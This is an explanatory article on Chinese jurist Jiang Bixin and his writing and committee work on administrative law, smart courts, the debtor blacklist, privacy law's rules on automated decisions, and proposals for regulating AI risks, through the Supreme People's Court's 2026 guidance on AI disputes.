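# Jiang Bixin on the legal regulation of AI and smart courts in China

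## Who is Jiang Bixin, and what offices did he speak from?

Jiang Bixin (江必新, born 1956) is a Chinese administrative-law scholar and former judge who has written on how the law should treat data and artificial intelligence (AI). He spent most of his career at the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, which decides cases and issues binding interpretations and policy for all courts. He later became a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature. In that role, he presented reports in 2021 on the draft of China's general privacy law.

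His name therefore appears on scholarly articles, on reports he delivered for a committee, and among the leaders of a court that was moving its work onto digital systems. Only the articles give his own opinion. The committee reports set out what the committee agreed, and the court's policies were institutional decisions that may not reflect the views of any one leader.

### Career

Jiang comes from Zhijiang in Hubei province and joined the Communist Party in August 1975, according to China Justice Observer's undated profile, *Judge Jiang Bixin (江必新) of China's Supreme People's Court*. Most of the later dates come from secondary biographies. He earned a bachelor's degree in law in 1982 and a master's in Chinese legal history in 1985, both at what is now the Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing. Teachers there have traditionally helped draft national statutes. Huanqiu's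 *十年磨一剑,这所研究院如何炼成高校服务立法的“最强大脑”?* (2025), an admiring feature, lists Wang Lianchang, a pioneer of Chinese administrative-law theory, as one of them.

Jiang joined the Supreme People's Court in 1985 as an assistant judge in its research office, and in 1988 moved to the division that hears suits against the government. Courts were still hearing such cases under a clause in the trial Civil Procedure Law of 1982, which Wang Guisong (2026), in *中国行政法の基本構造に関する観察*, takes as a starting point of modern Chinese administrative law. The legislature did not pass a separate Administrative Litigation Law until 1989. Jiang became deputy head of the division in 1995 and later its head. Between 2001 and 2003 he studied for a doctorate in constitutional and administrative law at Peking University.

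Jiang was twice a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court. He first held the post from 2002 to 2004, then ran the Hunan High People's Court, the province's top court, until 2007. He returned to Beijing in December 2007. Summaries that list him as vice-president continuously from 2002 to 2020 omit the Hunan years. In December 2016 he also took charge of the Third Circuit Court, one of the benches that hear the Supreme People's Court's cases outside the capital. He left the court's Party leadership in April 2020. The biographies date his committee post from 2018 to 2023, the full term of the 13th NPC, which would mean that he held senior positions in both the court and the legislature for about two years.

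### What a vice-president of the court does

A vice-president of the Supreme People's Court helps to run it as well as judging cases, and holds other posts alongside that one. China Justice Observer lists Jiang as vice-president, as deputy secretary of the court's Party group, which exercises Party leadership inside the court, and as a member of its judicial committee, the senior judges who adopt the court's interpretations of law. The court's page on its current president, *Zhang Jun*, lists the same combination one rank higher. For a time Jiang also sat on the standing committee of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's anti-corruption body.

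The legislature controls these appointments and can also remove officeholders. The NPC yearbook, *全国人民代表大会年鉴* (2014), records the Standing Committee naming the heads of the first two circuit courts. JURIST's *China legislature removes high court vice president without explanation* (2008) reported that legislators voted to remove Huang Songyou, whom Party officials had reportedly detained earlier that month in a corruption case.

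Much of a vice-president's work is representing the court. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor described vice-presidents travelling from Gansu to Guangxi to hear what NPC delegates thought of the court's work and its plans for 2014. Vice-presidents also speak for the court abroad and to foreign judges, so a speech given in one vice-president's name may state the court's policy.

Court presidents and division heads long approved judgments that other judges had written, but their power over individual rulings has weakened, at least on paper. The Supreme People's Court (2015) stated that those who try a case should decide it and take responsibility for the decision. By mid-2016, 693 courts had joined the pilot reforms, and the pilot courts had stopped requiring such approval in the great majority of cases, according to the news site Zhejiang Online (浙江在线, 2016).

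### What he thought administrative law was for

Administrative law empowers, limits and guides officials. It determines who may grant a licence or impose a fine, what steps they must follow, and where a citizen can go when officials get it wrong. Wang Guisong sees its mission as controlling administrative power. Other Chinese scholars have treated it as a tool for managing the public, or as a way to balance official power and private rights.

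Jiang answered that the purpose had grown over time. He made this argument in *社会治理新模式与行政法的第三形态* ("A new model of social governance and the third form of administrative law") (Jiang and Shao, 2010), an article he wrote with Shao Changmao, then a doctoral student. Jiang signed it as a professor at Central South University, although he was a vice-president of the court at the time.

In Jiang and Shao's account, the state at first held all public power, and citizens held freedoms against it. Administrative law had to control the state through rule-making, procedure and judicial review, and its guiding idea was liberty. As the market economy grew, citizens also acquired claims on the government for welfare and services. The law then had to authorise and serve as well as control, and equality became the guiding idea. In 2010 they saw a further stage emerging, in which associations and private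 persons carry out part of the public business. At this stage the law must foster self-government and participation in addition to its earlier tasks, including the control of power, and its guiding idea is democracy.

The article ties the new stage to the official formula in which the Party committee leads, the government takes responsibility, society cooperates and the public participates. Its examples of "democracy" are village committees, universities and professional associations running their own affairs within that arrangement, and the term does not cover competition for national office.

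The more practical half of the article is about keeping public power under law when bodies outside government exercise it. An accountants' institute can strike a member off the register, and an airline captain can give orders that everyone on board must obey. The doctrine at the time recognised only government organs and organisations authorised by some enactment, so it did not cover a body that in fact ran public affairs without such authority. Jiang and Shao wanted to extend the category to any organisation with public-management functions. They drew support from one of the Supreme People's Court's own interpretations, on administrative licensing, which had left out the usual words about authorisation, though they admitted that its drafters may not have meant anything by the omission. Jiang was one of the court's leaders, but here he wrote as a scholar and read its text more boldly than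 the court perhaps intended.

They refused to say that outsourcing is always allowed or always forbidden, and made it depend on the task:

- Where the government must act in person, as with coercive measures, it may not hand the task over.
- Where it must see that a task gets done but need not do it itself, handing it over requires a legal basis in principle.
- Where it provides a service by choice, it generally needs no explicit authority to bring in others.

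Even then the state remains the guarantor, an idea they took from German law. It has to keep essentials such as water and electricity running, hold monopoly providers to fair prices and decent quality, and sometimes compensate for harm done by whoever took on the task. They cited rural health care as a warning, because the state had withdrawn from it and some farmers could no longer afford treatment.

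They were pragmatic about remedies. Chinese public law put more duties on officials than private law did, but made them pay less when they broke them. So when a dispute might belong to either, they proposed letting the citizen choose which route to take. This would get the claimant into court without first settling the theoretical question.

The abstract of another of Jiang's articles, *严格依法办事* ("Acting strictly according to law"), summarizes his wider position as achieving a substantive rule of law through formal justice. The law should be good and its results just, but the way to achieve this is through rules and their interpretation. He counts citizens, along with officials and judges, among those who put the law into effect, and he lists the handling of bad laws among the problems a strict approach must solve.

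### Smart courts and the list of judgment defaulters

A smart court (智慧法院) uses digital systems, now including AI, for filing, trial, enforcement and its own management. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *中国法院信息化发展报告*, a report on the digitisation of Chinese courts, divide the programme into smart trial, smart enforcement, smart service and smart management. In April 2025, Deng Xiuming, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, told foreign chief justices that the programme consists of linked court networks, a unified data platform and AI tools. He added that human judges remain solely responsible for legal decisions (Supreme People's Court, *Deng Xiuming addresses SCO chief justices meeting on AI application in judiciary*, 2025).

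Enforcement, the stage at which a court makes the losing party pay, shows how the parts work together. Suppose a company wins a debt case and the debtor ignores the judgment. The court handles the enforcement file on a nationally connected network, which Wang Lijuan, an enforcement judge at the top court, describes in *The IT Construction in the Chinese Courts*. The court can search a national database, set up in 2014, for the debtor's bank deposits, online accounts, property, vehicles and shares, according to Xinhua's *Supreme court vows to enforce judgments* (2019). In some areas it can use the same system to freeze and transfer the money. If the debtor can pay and still refuses, the court adds the name to a public list, and banks, airlines and internet companies turn the person away. Zhejiang Online reported that a Beijing debtor surnamed Wang could not rent a car after being listed, then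 contacted the Haidian District People's Court and complied with the judgment.

The list has a longer public record than most of the programme, and it began while Jiang was a vice-president. The court's judicial committee adopted the rule behind it on 1 July 2013. Jiang's profile lists him as a member of that committee but gives no dates. But it was Liu Guixiang, the head of enforcement, who explained the scheme to the press, saying it would push debtors to meet their obligations and "help build a social credit system" (Zhang, 2013, *Blacklist on way for court defiance*). The court learned about data-driven justice partly through the list in Jiang's time, but reports of the launch give no grounds for calling the list his project.

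The database opened on 24 October 2013. Within eleven days it held 31,259 entries, 25,625 of them individuals and the rest companies and other organisations. About half the entries concerned people who had obstructed enforcement through forged evidence, violence, threats or similar means, and 7.46% concerned evasion through sham lawsuits or hidden assets, according to Lu (2013), in *让老赖“网上有名，脚下无路”*. The court was already sharing the names with Bank of China and China Construction Bank, according to Cao (2013), in *Top court releases debtor blacklist*.

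The list grew very fast. By the end of February 2016 the court had published 3.38 million entries, and the authorities had blocked 3.9 million attempts to fly and 780,000 to travel by train, according to a court white paper that Zhejiang Online (2016) summarised. The court credited the penalties with getting more than 10% of listed debtors to pay or settle, but close to 90% had not. The 10% figure is the court's own, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many of those debtors would have paid anyway.

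As amended by the Supreme People's Court (2017), the rule requires courts to list debtors who can pay but refuse, and those who obstruct or evade enforcement, breach the duty to report assets, ignore a spending ban or break a settlement without good reason. Entries last two years for everything except simple refusal, and a court can add one to three more years in serious cases. It may not list someone for refusing to pay if that person has given adequate security or if assets already seized would cover the debt. The legal difficulty is telling people who will not pay from people who cannot. Someone has to judge this, because a database of unpaid judgments does not record the difference.

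The court has since acknowledged the worry. In January 2024 its president, Zhang Jun, called for more precise and humane enforcement and said the rules were being revised, according to China Daily's *Top Court vows pressure on judgment debtors while pushing for humanized measures* (2024). Two years later China Daily reported that the number of people on the list had fallen for the second year in a row. It quoted the deputy head of enforcement, Shao Changmao, who has the same name as Jiang's 2010 co-author and may or may not be the same man.

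AI makes the question of who decides more pressing. In *强制执行智能化对立法的挑战与回应*, Wang Qi found that AI was already widely used for asset searches and credit penalties, but the rules on its role were unclear. He suggested that a new civil enforcement law might recognise intelligent machines as enforcement actors in their own right, which is hard to reconcile with Deng's insistence on human responsibility.

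### How a bill passes, and what a committee report is

That enforcement law went to the NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body that passes most national laws between the NPC's annual full sessions. The State Council, the Supreme People's Court, the NPC's special committees, or a group of ten or more Standing Committee members can submit bills to it. The Council of Chairpersons, the Standing Committee's steering group, decides whether a bill goes on the agenda and can ask a committee to examine it first or advise the sponsor to rework it. *中国立法法の改正について（２）*, by the Japanese lawyer 白出, goes through these provisions article by article.

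A bill normally has three readings, and the Constitution and Law Committee does much of its work between them. The NPC Standing Committee's *Decision on the Functions and Duties of the Constitution and Law Committee* (2018) gave it the duties of the former Law Committee, including the review of draft laws, and added work on interpreting and enforcing the constitution. The committee works with a staff body, the Legislative Affairs Commission. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan, 2018) follows the commission's officials through the whole legislative process.

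The environmental code of 2025 is a recent example. After the second reading of its parts, the legislature published the drafts for comment and sought the views of NPC deputies. Committee members and staff met government departments and scholars in Beijing and made research trips to Zhejiang and Jiangxi. The committee met on 2 December, with officials from the relevant ministries attending, and again on 16 December. It then reported its changes provision by provision in *《中华人民共和国生态环境法典（草案）》修改情况的汇报* (2025). For instance, some Standing Committee members wanted an article on environmental education to mention "ecological culture", and the committee recommended adding it.

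Every proposal in such a report follows that pattern, in which someone suggested a change and the committee studied it and recommends it. The person delivering the report, as Jiang did for the privacy law, never uses "I", so the text doesn't show whether he argued for or against a clause in the meeting.

The Standing Committee gave the court's civil enforcement bill a first reading in June 2022. Consultation then exposed a disagreement over whether enforcement should stay inside the courts or move to another body. The committee explained in its *关于终止审议《中华人民共和国民事强制执行法（草案）》的报告* (2024) that the Party leadership had to settle that question before the legislature could go on. Because two years had passed without a second reading, the Legislation Law allowed the Council of Chairpersons to end deliberation, and the bill lapsed.

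## What did he contribute to lawmaking on data and AI?

Jiang's best-documented role in Chinese data law was presenting the Constitution and Law Committee's reports on the Personal Information Protection Law, China's general privacy law, in April and August 2021. The law applies to AI when a program uses personal data to make decisions about people. The committee revised the bill's provisions on such decisions both times, and in August it proposed a ban on using these programs to overcharge customers.

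### Using AI to make laws

Jiang probably also wrote about AI as a tool for legislators. An article titled *互联网、大数据、人工智能与科学立法* ("The internet, big data, AI and scientific legislation") seems to be his, perhaps co-written with Zheng Lihua in 2018, but its authorship, date and argument are unconfirmed. His view of what AI can do for a legislature is therefore unclear, and it can't be inferred from other scholars' views.

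Scientific legislation (科学立法) is the official principle that laws should rest on evidence and fit social reality. The 2015 text of the Legislation Law requires lawmakers to start from actual conditions and to assign rights and duties "scientifically and reasonably". Finding out what those conditions are is a practical problem in a country of China's size. Two legal scholars at Jilin University, Qian Dajun and Su Hang (2018), proposed using AI to help solve it in *人工智能视阈下我国立法决策模式之转变*, an article on how AI might change legislative decision-making.

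They start from the problem that legislators have more information than they have time to read. In their account, the Chinese legislature has coped by passing short, general laws and filling them in later, by leaving much of the drafting to ministries and local congresses, and by trying rules out in one place before extending them. Each of these practices has a drawback. General laws leave the Supreme People's Court to fill the gaps, which can amount to making law. Ministries write their own interests into bills. Pilots usually test a single option, and officials who have spent money on one rarely report that it failed.

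Qian and Su saw uses for AI before, during and after drafting. It could collect evidence on local customs and on who would resist a rule, check a draft against existing law, and track how the law worked once in force. The legislative staff of Tianjin's people's congress were already using a commercial platform to look for legal conflicts in local documents. Forecasting was more speculative. They cited a foreign start-up that had reportedly predicted legislative outcomes with 94% accuracy, but if that figure measures whether bills pass, it is little evidence that anyone can forecast a law's effects.

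Better information helps lawmakers only up to a point, as one of Qian and Su's own examples shows. China's road traffic law of 2003 made drivers liable for hitting pedestrians even when the driver was not at fault, though a court could reduce the amount. A 2007 amendment capped a blameless driver's share at 10%. Qian and Su thought the first version rested on a reflex to side with the apparently weaker party. Fuller information might have corrected that reflex, as they suggest, but how much a blameless driver should pay is mostly a question about fairness, which accident data would not settle.

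They accepted the general point and concluded that AI should supplement legislators, not replace them. AI cannot choose between competing values, and data from an unequal society can lead it to overlook people who leave few records. AI also lets officials see more of people's private lives and makes officials' decisions harder for outsiders to follow.

### The first draft and the April report

In its reports on the privacy law, the committee described public consultation, field trips and meetings, but no AI tools. Work on the law began well before Jiang appeared in the record. The Legislative Affairs Commission started drafting it in 2018 with the Party's central cyberspace office. At a bill's first reading, the sponsor explains it to the full Standing Committee, according to ICD NEWS (2018), a Japanese legal journal. Liu Junchen, a deputy head of the commission, did this for the privacy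 bill on 13 October 2020. The NPC Standing Committee's gazette (2021) prints Liu's explanation, the committee's reports and the final law together.

Liu told the legislators that China had 900 million internet users and more than three million apps, and that companies, institutions and individuals were gathering and selling personal data at will. The draft's central rule required anyone handling personal data to tell people and get their consent first, except in cases such as public health emergencies. A Data Security Law was already before the Standing Committee, and Liu said the privacy bill would not repeat its supervisory measures. It is unclear whether Jiang reported on the Data Security Law.

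Jiang presented the committee's first round of changes the following spring. The gazette dates his report 16 April 2021, but that cannot be right because he told the Standing Committee about a committee meeting held on 20 April. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), an English version of the draft released after that second reading, came out on 29 April, so he must have spoken between 20 and 29 April. The gazette's date may be a misprint for 26 April.

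By then the committee had consulted provinces, ministries, companies and researchers, published the draft for comment, and visited Beijing, Shenzhen and Hunan. Under its proposals, anyone using automated decision-making to market or push information to people would have to offer them either an option not based on their personal traits or a way to refuse. The national cyberspace authority would coordinate special rules and standards for new technologies, including facial recognition and AI. The law therefore contains few rules that mention AI by name, and much would depend on what the authority wrote later.

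The committee proposed extra duties for very large platforms. Each would have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how it handled personal data. It would also have to publish regular reports on its own conduct and stop serving any seller or service provider on the platform that seriously broke the data rules, which makes a private company responsible for policing other companies. The supervisory body is the weak point because even the final law does not specify who chooses its members, and a platform may choose lenient ones if the choice is left to it.

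Under the first draft's compensation rule, a data handler that could prove it was not at fault might have its liability reduced or removed. Under the April version, a handler that harms someone's data rights is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. Both versions put the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because an outsider can rarely see what happened inside its systems. But the April version is better for a company that proves it was not at fault, because it then owes nothing, whereas under the first draft it might still have owed a reduced sum. Companies were among those who had asked for the change.

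### The August report and the final vote

Jiang returned on 17 August with the committee's report on its deliberations. This time the committee singled out apps that collect too much data, the trade in leaked data, and 大数据杀熟, the practice of using data on regular customers to charge them more. It recommended forbidding unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade when a business uses personal data to make automated decisions. It also recommended that regulators test apps, publish the results and suspend apps that broke the law.

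Another addition was data portability, the right to have one's data moved from one company to another. Some Standing Committee members, ministries, experts and members of the public had suggested borrowing it from foreign laws. The committee agreed, but only for transfers that meet conditions set by the cyberspace authority. A user leaving a social network therefore could not tell from the statute whether they could transfer years of messages to another company.

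The second draft already required a parent's or guardian's consent to handle the personal data of children under 14. The committee now proposed to treat all of this data as sensitive, like medical records and bank accounts. A company may handle sensitive data only for a specific purpose, and only if it has sufficient need, protects the data strictly and assesses the risks beforehand. A homework app with parental consent would still need a good reason to store even a ten-year-old's nickname, and it would need separate rules for children's data.

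The committee also wanted Article 1 to state that the law rests on the constitution. Those who suggested this cited the constitution's provisions on human rights, personal dignity and the privacy of correspondence. The committee also authorised the cyberspace authority to write separate rules for smaller businesses, after some members, companies and experts had asked for lower compliance costs.

The step closest to scientific legislation came on 28 July, when the Legislative Affairs Commission invited NPC deputies, scholars, local officials and company representatives to assess the bill. They considered whether its main rules were workable, whether the timing was right, and what problems it might cause. Jiang reported that they generally found it comprehensive and wanted it passed soon. Such an assessment can catch impractical clauses, but it is weaker evidence that the law would work, because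 the commission that organised it had also helped to write the bill.

Standing Committee members discussed the third draft in groups on the afternoon of 17 August, and the Constitution and Law Committee met that evening to go through their comments. Its last report, dated 19 August, does not include any speaker's name. The Standing Committee passed the law on 20 August, and it took effect on 1 November.

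### A shopper who pays more

Suppose Lin sees a hotel room on a travel app for 460 yuan, while a friend using the app for the first time sees the same room at the same moment for 400 yuan. The app's program has raised Lin's price because her past bookings show that she seldom compares prices. This fits the law's definition of automated decision-making, in which a program analyses someone's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and a decision follows.

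Liu's October 2020 explanation listed automated decision-making among the uses of personal data that needed their own rules, but it did not mention price discrimination.

Under the second draft, as DigiChina translated it, Lin could have tried three things. First, she could have argued that the extra 60 yuan was unfair, because the company had to make its automated decisions transparent and their results fair and reasonable. The company would have answered that sellers have always charged different people different prices. Second, she could have asked for offers that ignored her personal traits, or refused the personalised ones, but this rule covered marketing and pushed information, and a price shown in reply to her own search might count as neither. Third, she could have demanded an explanation and refused a decision made by the program alone, but only if the decision had a major influence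 on her rights and interests, and 60 yuan probably would not meet that test.

The August change gave her a better argument. Article 24 of the final law forbids "unreasonable" differences in price and other terms, whether or not the effect on her is large, so she no longer has to rely on a general duty of fairness. But the law does not define "unreasonable". If the company calls her friend's price a discount for new customers, a court or regulator has to decide whether it is an ordinary promotion or a disguised surcharge on loyal customers. They can look at how the program set the price, but the answer also depends on what kinds of different treatment people should have to accept.

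The committee's reports don't list two smaller changes to the article, and mention only that the committee also made some changes of wording. The final text requires results to be "fair and just", where the second draft had "fair and reasonable", and the way to refuse personalised marketing must now be "convenient". The second change matters more for Lin, since a refusal button that was hard to find would be of little use to her.

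She could complain to the authorities or sue. In court, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault, but she would still have to show that it infringed her rights and caused her a loss. Damages are based on her loss or the company's gain, and few people would sue over 60 yuan. The law therefore also lets prosecutors and certain consumer organisations sue when a company has infringed the rights of many people. The committee added the consumer organisations in its last report, at the request of the China Consumers Association. In serious cases, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

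The company should also have assessed the pricing program before using it and kept the records for at least three years. A regulator could ask for them. That may be the most useful provision for someone like Lin, who can see her own price but normally can't know what others paid.

### How much of this was Jiang's own?

The two reports do not show that Jiang was responsible for the ban on price discrimination. His name heads both, but they are written in the committee's usual impersonal form and repeat set phrases from its December 2018 report on the revision of the Judges Law.

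The proposals also changed between reports. In April, Jiang presented a proposal that a dead person's close relatives should exercise that person's data rights. After some Standing Committee members and experts objected, he presented a narrower version in August. It would let relatives see, copy, correct or delete the data only for their own lawful and proper interests, and only if the person had not arranged otherwise. It is unclear which version, if either, Jiang himself agreed with.

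On 17 August Jiang reported that the committee wanted to let employers process employees' personal data without consent where staff management required it. Some members thought this too loose. By 19 August the committee had limited such processing to what was necessary under lawfully made workplace rules and lawfully signed collective contracts.

His experience as a judge may have influenced the committee's discussions. The committee held a meeting to hear from the court system before the August report, but the report does not record what the judges asked for or whether Jiang took up any of their requests.

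Article 37 of the law is narrower than the position Jiang took in his 2010 paper with Shao Changmao. It applies the rules for state organs to organisations that manage public affairs only if laws or regulations have authorised them to do so, a condition the two men had wanted to drop. An association without that authority counts as an ordinary data handler. In this setting the narrower category may protect people better, because a body outside it cannot use the exceptions available to state organs, such as skipping notice when notice would hinder their official duties. Jiang may have accepted the clause for that reason, changed his mind since 2010, or presented a clause he would have written differently.

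## How does he propose to regulate the risks of AI?

Jiang's clearest statement on AI risk is an article on digital ethics published in 2024, the year after his committee term ended. He wrote it with Liu Zhuoquan at Hunan University's law school. They argue that law alone cannot handle the dangers of digital technology and AI, and that China also needs ethical rules that apply throughout a technology's life. The abstract describes how to build a system of such rules but includes no liability rule, penalty or enforcement agency. Jiang's older work on administrative law, which is not about AI, is the best guide to who he thinks should answer for a harmful decision.

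### The risks he names

Jiang and Liu Zhuoquan (2024), in *论数字伦理体系的建构* ("On the construction of a digital ethical system"), start from the idea that digital technology and AI have good and bad sides. In the abstract, they mention threats to network security and "ethical technology risk" (伦理技术风险), and say that digital technology severely challenges traditional ethics.

It also does not mention loss of human control, or present harms such as bias, loss of privacy and unclear liability. "Ethical technology risk" could cover all of them, so the phrase doesn't show which ones worried Jiang most. The harms most closely linked to his name are everyday ones, such as overcharging by algorithm and apps that collect too much data, but he described those on behalf of a committee.

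The article turns to ethics partly because legal norms and conventional governance have limits. For example, the privacy law bans "unreasonable" price differences, but no legislature could define in advance what is unreasonable for every pricing program. An agreed standard on how much more a travel app may charge loyal customers would at least give a judge a starting point.

### What he wants people to do

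The abstract makes four practical proposals, which amount to these rules:

- Those who write the rules must give everyone with a stake in them a substantial part in the process.
- They must set up institutions that cover the whole chain of a technology.
- They must standardise the design of all the relevant elements.
- Ethical review must continue through the technology's full life cycle, so one check before launch is not enough.

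For a hiring program, this could mean that job applicants help decide what it may consider, and that someone checks its results again a year after launch. But Jiang and Liu Zhuoquan do not specify in the abstract who would run the check or what would happen to an employer that skipped it.

This is a serious gap, because an ethical rule binds a company only when something else makes it enforceable, such as a licence condition, a contract or a court. Courts may be the easiest way to enforce one, because if liability depends on fault, a developer that ignored a recognised ethical check will find it harder to show that it took proper care.

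The article also lists five relationships that rule-makers must handle well, including the one between regulation and development. That is hard to disagree with, but the abstract gives no order of priority for cases where the two conflict. For example, if a hospital tested a diagnostic program for another year instead of using it now, the extra testing would catch more errors, but some patients would miss an earlier diagnosis.

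Jiang's other 2024 article, *以习近平法治思想引领数字中国建设*, written with Wang Xin, leans more towards development. It treats law mainly as a way to safeguard the building of a "digital China", which covers the economy, government, society, the environment and culture. It calls for complete legal norms, efficient implementation, strict supervision and strong safeguards. These four headings come from the Party's 2014 decision on the rule of law, so they reveal little about Jiang's own preferences.

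It is also unclear whether he wants one general AI law or separate rules for each field. Jiang and Liu Zhuoquan would start from "meta-rules", presumably rules about how to make other rules, and work down to concrete rules for particular periods, subjects, environments and fields. That design could take the form of a general AI law with detailed regulations beneath it, or several separate laws with shared principles. Neither abstract mentions a general AI law.

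### Who does what in a digital society

Jiang's account of how the state should share its work is older than his articles on digital technology. It appears in *推进社会依法治理 建设现代法治社会* ("Promoting law-based social governance, building a modern rule-of-law society"), an essay he signed as a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, probably in or before 2018. He wanted to sort out the relations between government, society and the market, and to end the idea that government can do everything. He combined this with Party leadership and with teaching the public about law, so the state would share its work without giving up political control.

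His 2010 article with Shao Changmao divides duties more clearly. Under this division, the state remains the guarantor of tasks it hands over, citizens take part and can sue, and public law covers any organisation that manages public affairs, whether or not a statute authorises it to.

The 2010 view would reach further than the privacy law if it were applied to platforms. A large shopping platform that bans a seller for breaking data rules is doing work that a regulator might otherwise do, so public-law standards could apply to the ban, and the seller could expect a fair procedure. Jiang and Shao did not discuss platforms. Some platform decisions are ordinary business, so a court would have to decide which ones count as public management.

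The 2010 article suggests that officials who use algorithms need a legal basis before handing over a task that the state must ensure is done, and that they remain responsible for it afterwards. Jiang's article on acting strictly according to law adds that officials should reach just results by applying and interpreting rules. A program's risk score is not a legal rule, so on that view an official could not refuse someone just because the score was high.

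### An automated refusal of a welfare claim

Suppose Ms Zhao, who has lost her job, applies to her county for a subsistence allowance. The county uses a company's program to check applicants against bank and vehicle records. The program finds a car in her name and rejects her application, but she sold the car for scrap two years ago and nobody updated the record.

The first question under the 2010 article is whether the county could delegate the decision at all. Refusing an allowance fits better among the tasks that the state may delegate if it has a legal basis than among coercive measures, which the government would have to carry out itself. If no law or regulation lets the county decide claims this way, the refusal is already open to challenge.

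Even if there is a legal basis, the county can't avoid responsibility by sending Ms Zhao to the software company. As guarantor, it has to make sure that people who qualify get the money, and it may have to compensate her for harm the company caused. She could challenge the refusal in court as an official decision. If it were unclear whether her complaint belonged under public or private law, Jiang and Shao would let her choose. The privacy law may also give her the right to an explanation and the right to refuse a decision made by a program alone.

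The 2024 ethics article would have the county act much earlier. Before buying the program, the county would consult people who claim the allowance, some of whom might point out that old vehicle records are often wrong. A design standard could require the program to send doubtful matches to an official. After launch, the county would track how many refusals it later reversed. These steps would help people who never complain, which matters because someone without an income may lack the time or money to sue.

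In his texts, Jiang does not settle whether Ms Zhao should receive the allowance while she waits, or whether the county can recover its costs from the company. It is also unclear how carefully an official must check a program's recommendation before the decision counts as the official's own.

### The scholars' draft and the planned law

Other Chinese scholars had by then drafted a complete AI law. A digital-law institute at a Shanghai university posted the draft on 16 March 2024, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft was a suggestion to lawmakers, with no legal force. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI policy documents, tags it with ten risk factors and 27 governance strategies,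 though a second editor had yet to check the tags.

The scholars' draft differs from Jiang's ethics article mainly in form. A statute can create duties, name a regulator and set penalties, while an ethical system needs some other source of authority. An AI law could also require companies to carry out the ethical reviews that Jiang and Liu Zhuoquan want, but there is no evidence that Jiang supported the draft.

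Their general aims are close to those of the wider debate. In a forum published as *人工智能法*, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discussed whether China needed an AI law and what it should contain. In the opening essay, the law's core aim was to give safety and development equal weight. The journal's editors wrote that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its goals, structure and specific rules. As with Jiang's five relationships, people can agree on the general balance but disagree about almost any particular product.

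The government took up the idea of a broad AI law but had not passed one by late 2026. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, according to Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong (2026) in *智能之治*. They describe China's approach as regulating separate fields first and writing a unified law when conditions are ready. They also quote the national five-year plan, which calls for managing AI risks over the full life cycle, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. Jiang and Liu Zhuoquan had used similar language about ethics two years earlier, but nothing shows that they influenced the plan.

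*专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (Chen Bin, 2026) reports that in September Li Shuguang, the dean of Tianjin University's law school, urged lawmakers to speed up a basic AI law. Li was concerned about AI agents, programs that can act as well as produce text, and wanted rules on their identity, authorisation, records and control. *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (Chen Lu, 2026) reports that Yang Xiangbin, a Justice Ministry official, was still calling for progress on AI legislation in the autumn.

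### The court's guidance on AI disputes

On 7 September 2026, ahead of the new law, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion of 24 articles on how courts should handle disputes involving AI. Caixin's *AI治理* (2026) calls it the first such document from any country's highest court. The opinion applies existing statutes, including the Civil Code and the privacy law, to new situations. Jiang had left the court's leadership six years earlier, and there is no sign that he helped to write it.

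Xinhua's *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) sets out several of the rules:

- Someone who uses AI to make a recognisable digital figure from another person's name or image, and uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights. A similar rule protects voices.
- If a chatbot produces harmful false content on its own, the affected person can notify the provider. A provider that then fails to act promptly is liable for the damage.
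- A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce infringing content is liable. The provider can be liable too if it ignores a notice.
- A business that uses an algorithm to impose unreasonable price differences is liable for the harm this causes.

A victim can also ask a court for an injunction. For example, a woman with evidence that someone has put her face into a sexual video can ask the court to order the user and the platform to stop it, if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair.

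The opinion consistently ties liability to fault. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, explains that developers, operators and users are each liable according to their fault and their degree of technical control. None of them can escape liability by saying that AI generated the content. In accidents involving driver-assistance systems, responsibility is divided between the driver and the product in proportion to fault. These rules are much more definite than anything in the abstracts of Jiang's 2024 articles.

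But Fang points out that the standard for judging fault and the limits on liability for open-source models still need work. The opinion also sets no uniform rule on whether AI output can have copyright, or whether training a model on other people's works infringes their copyright.

Jiang's approach could fill a gap in the rule on chatbots. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a teacher, and parents read it before he finds out. The provider must act once he complains, but by then the school may have suspended him. Under the notice rule alone, he may struggle to get compensation for the earlier harm. Testing the system before launch for false claims about private individuals might have prevented that harm, and life-cycle review is meant to prompt such testing.

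The opinion is less useful to Ms Zhao, whose complaint is against a government office. The rules Xinhua describes mostly concern wrongs by private users and companies, and Caixin's partial list of the underlying statutes leaves out the Administrative Litigation Law. Jiang's older work is therefore a better guide to her complaint than the court's newest guidance.

### Does this kind of scholarship solve real problems?

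In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), the criminal-law scholar Liu Yanhong accepted that lawyers have a duty to design rules for new technology, but argued that research on AI and law had become "anti-intellectual". She said scholars were attaching AI to legal concepts more or less at random, inventing false problems, mistaking ordinary questions about applying the law for new foundational ones, and presenting policy or technical questions as legal theory. One of the fashionable topics she pointed to was the criminal responsibility of AI itself.

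The complaint was about the field rather than Jiang, and it has persisted. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, acknowledged that neglect of basic legal theory had led critics to accuse digital-law research of creating an academic bubble. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, wrote that the field was still often accused of being "anti-intellectual".

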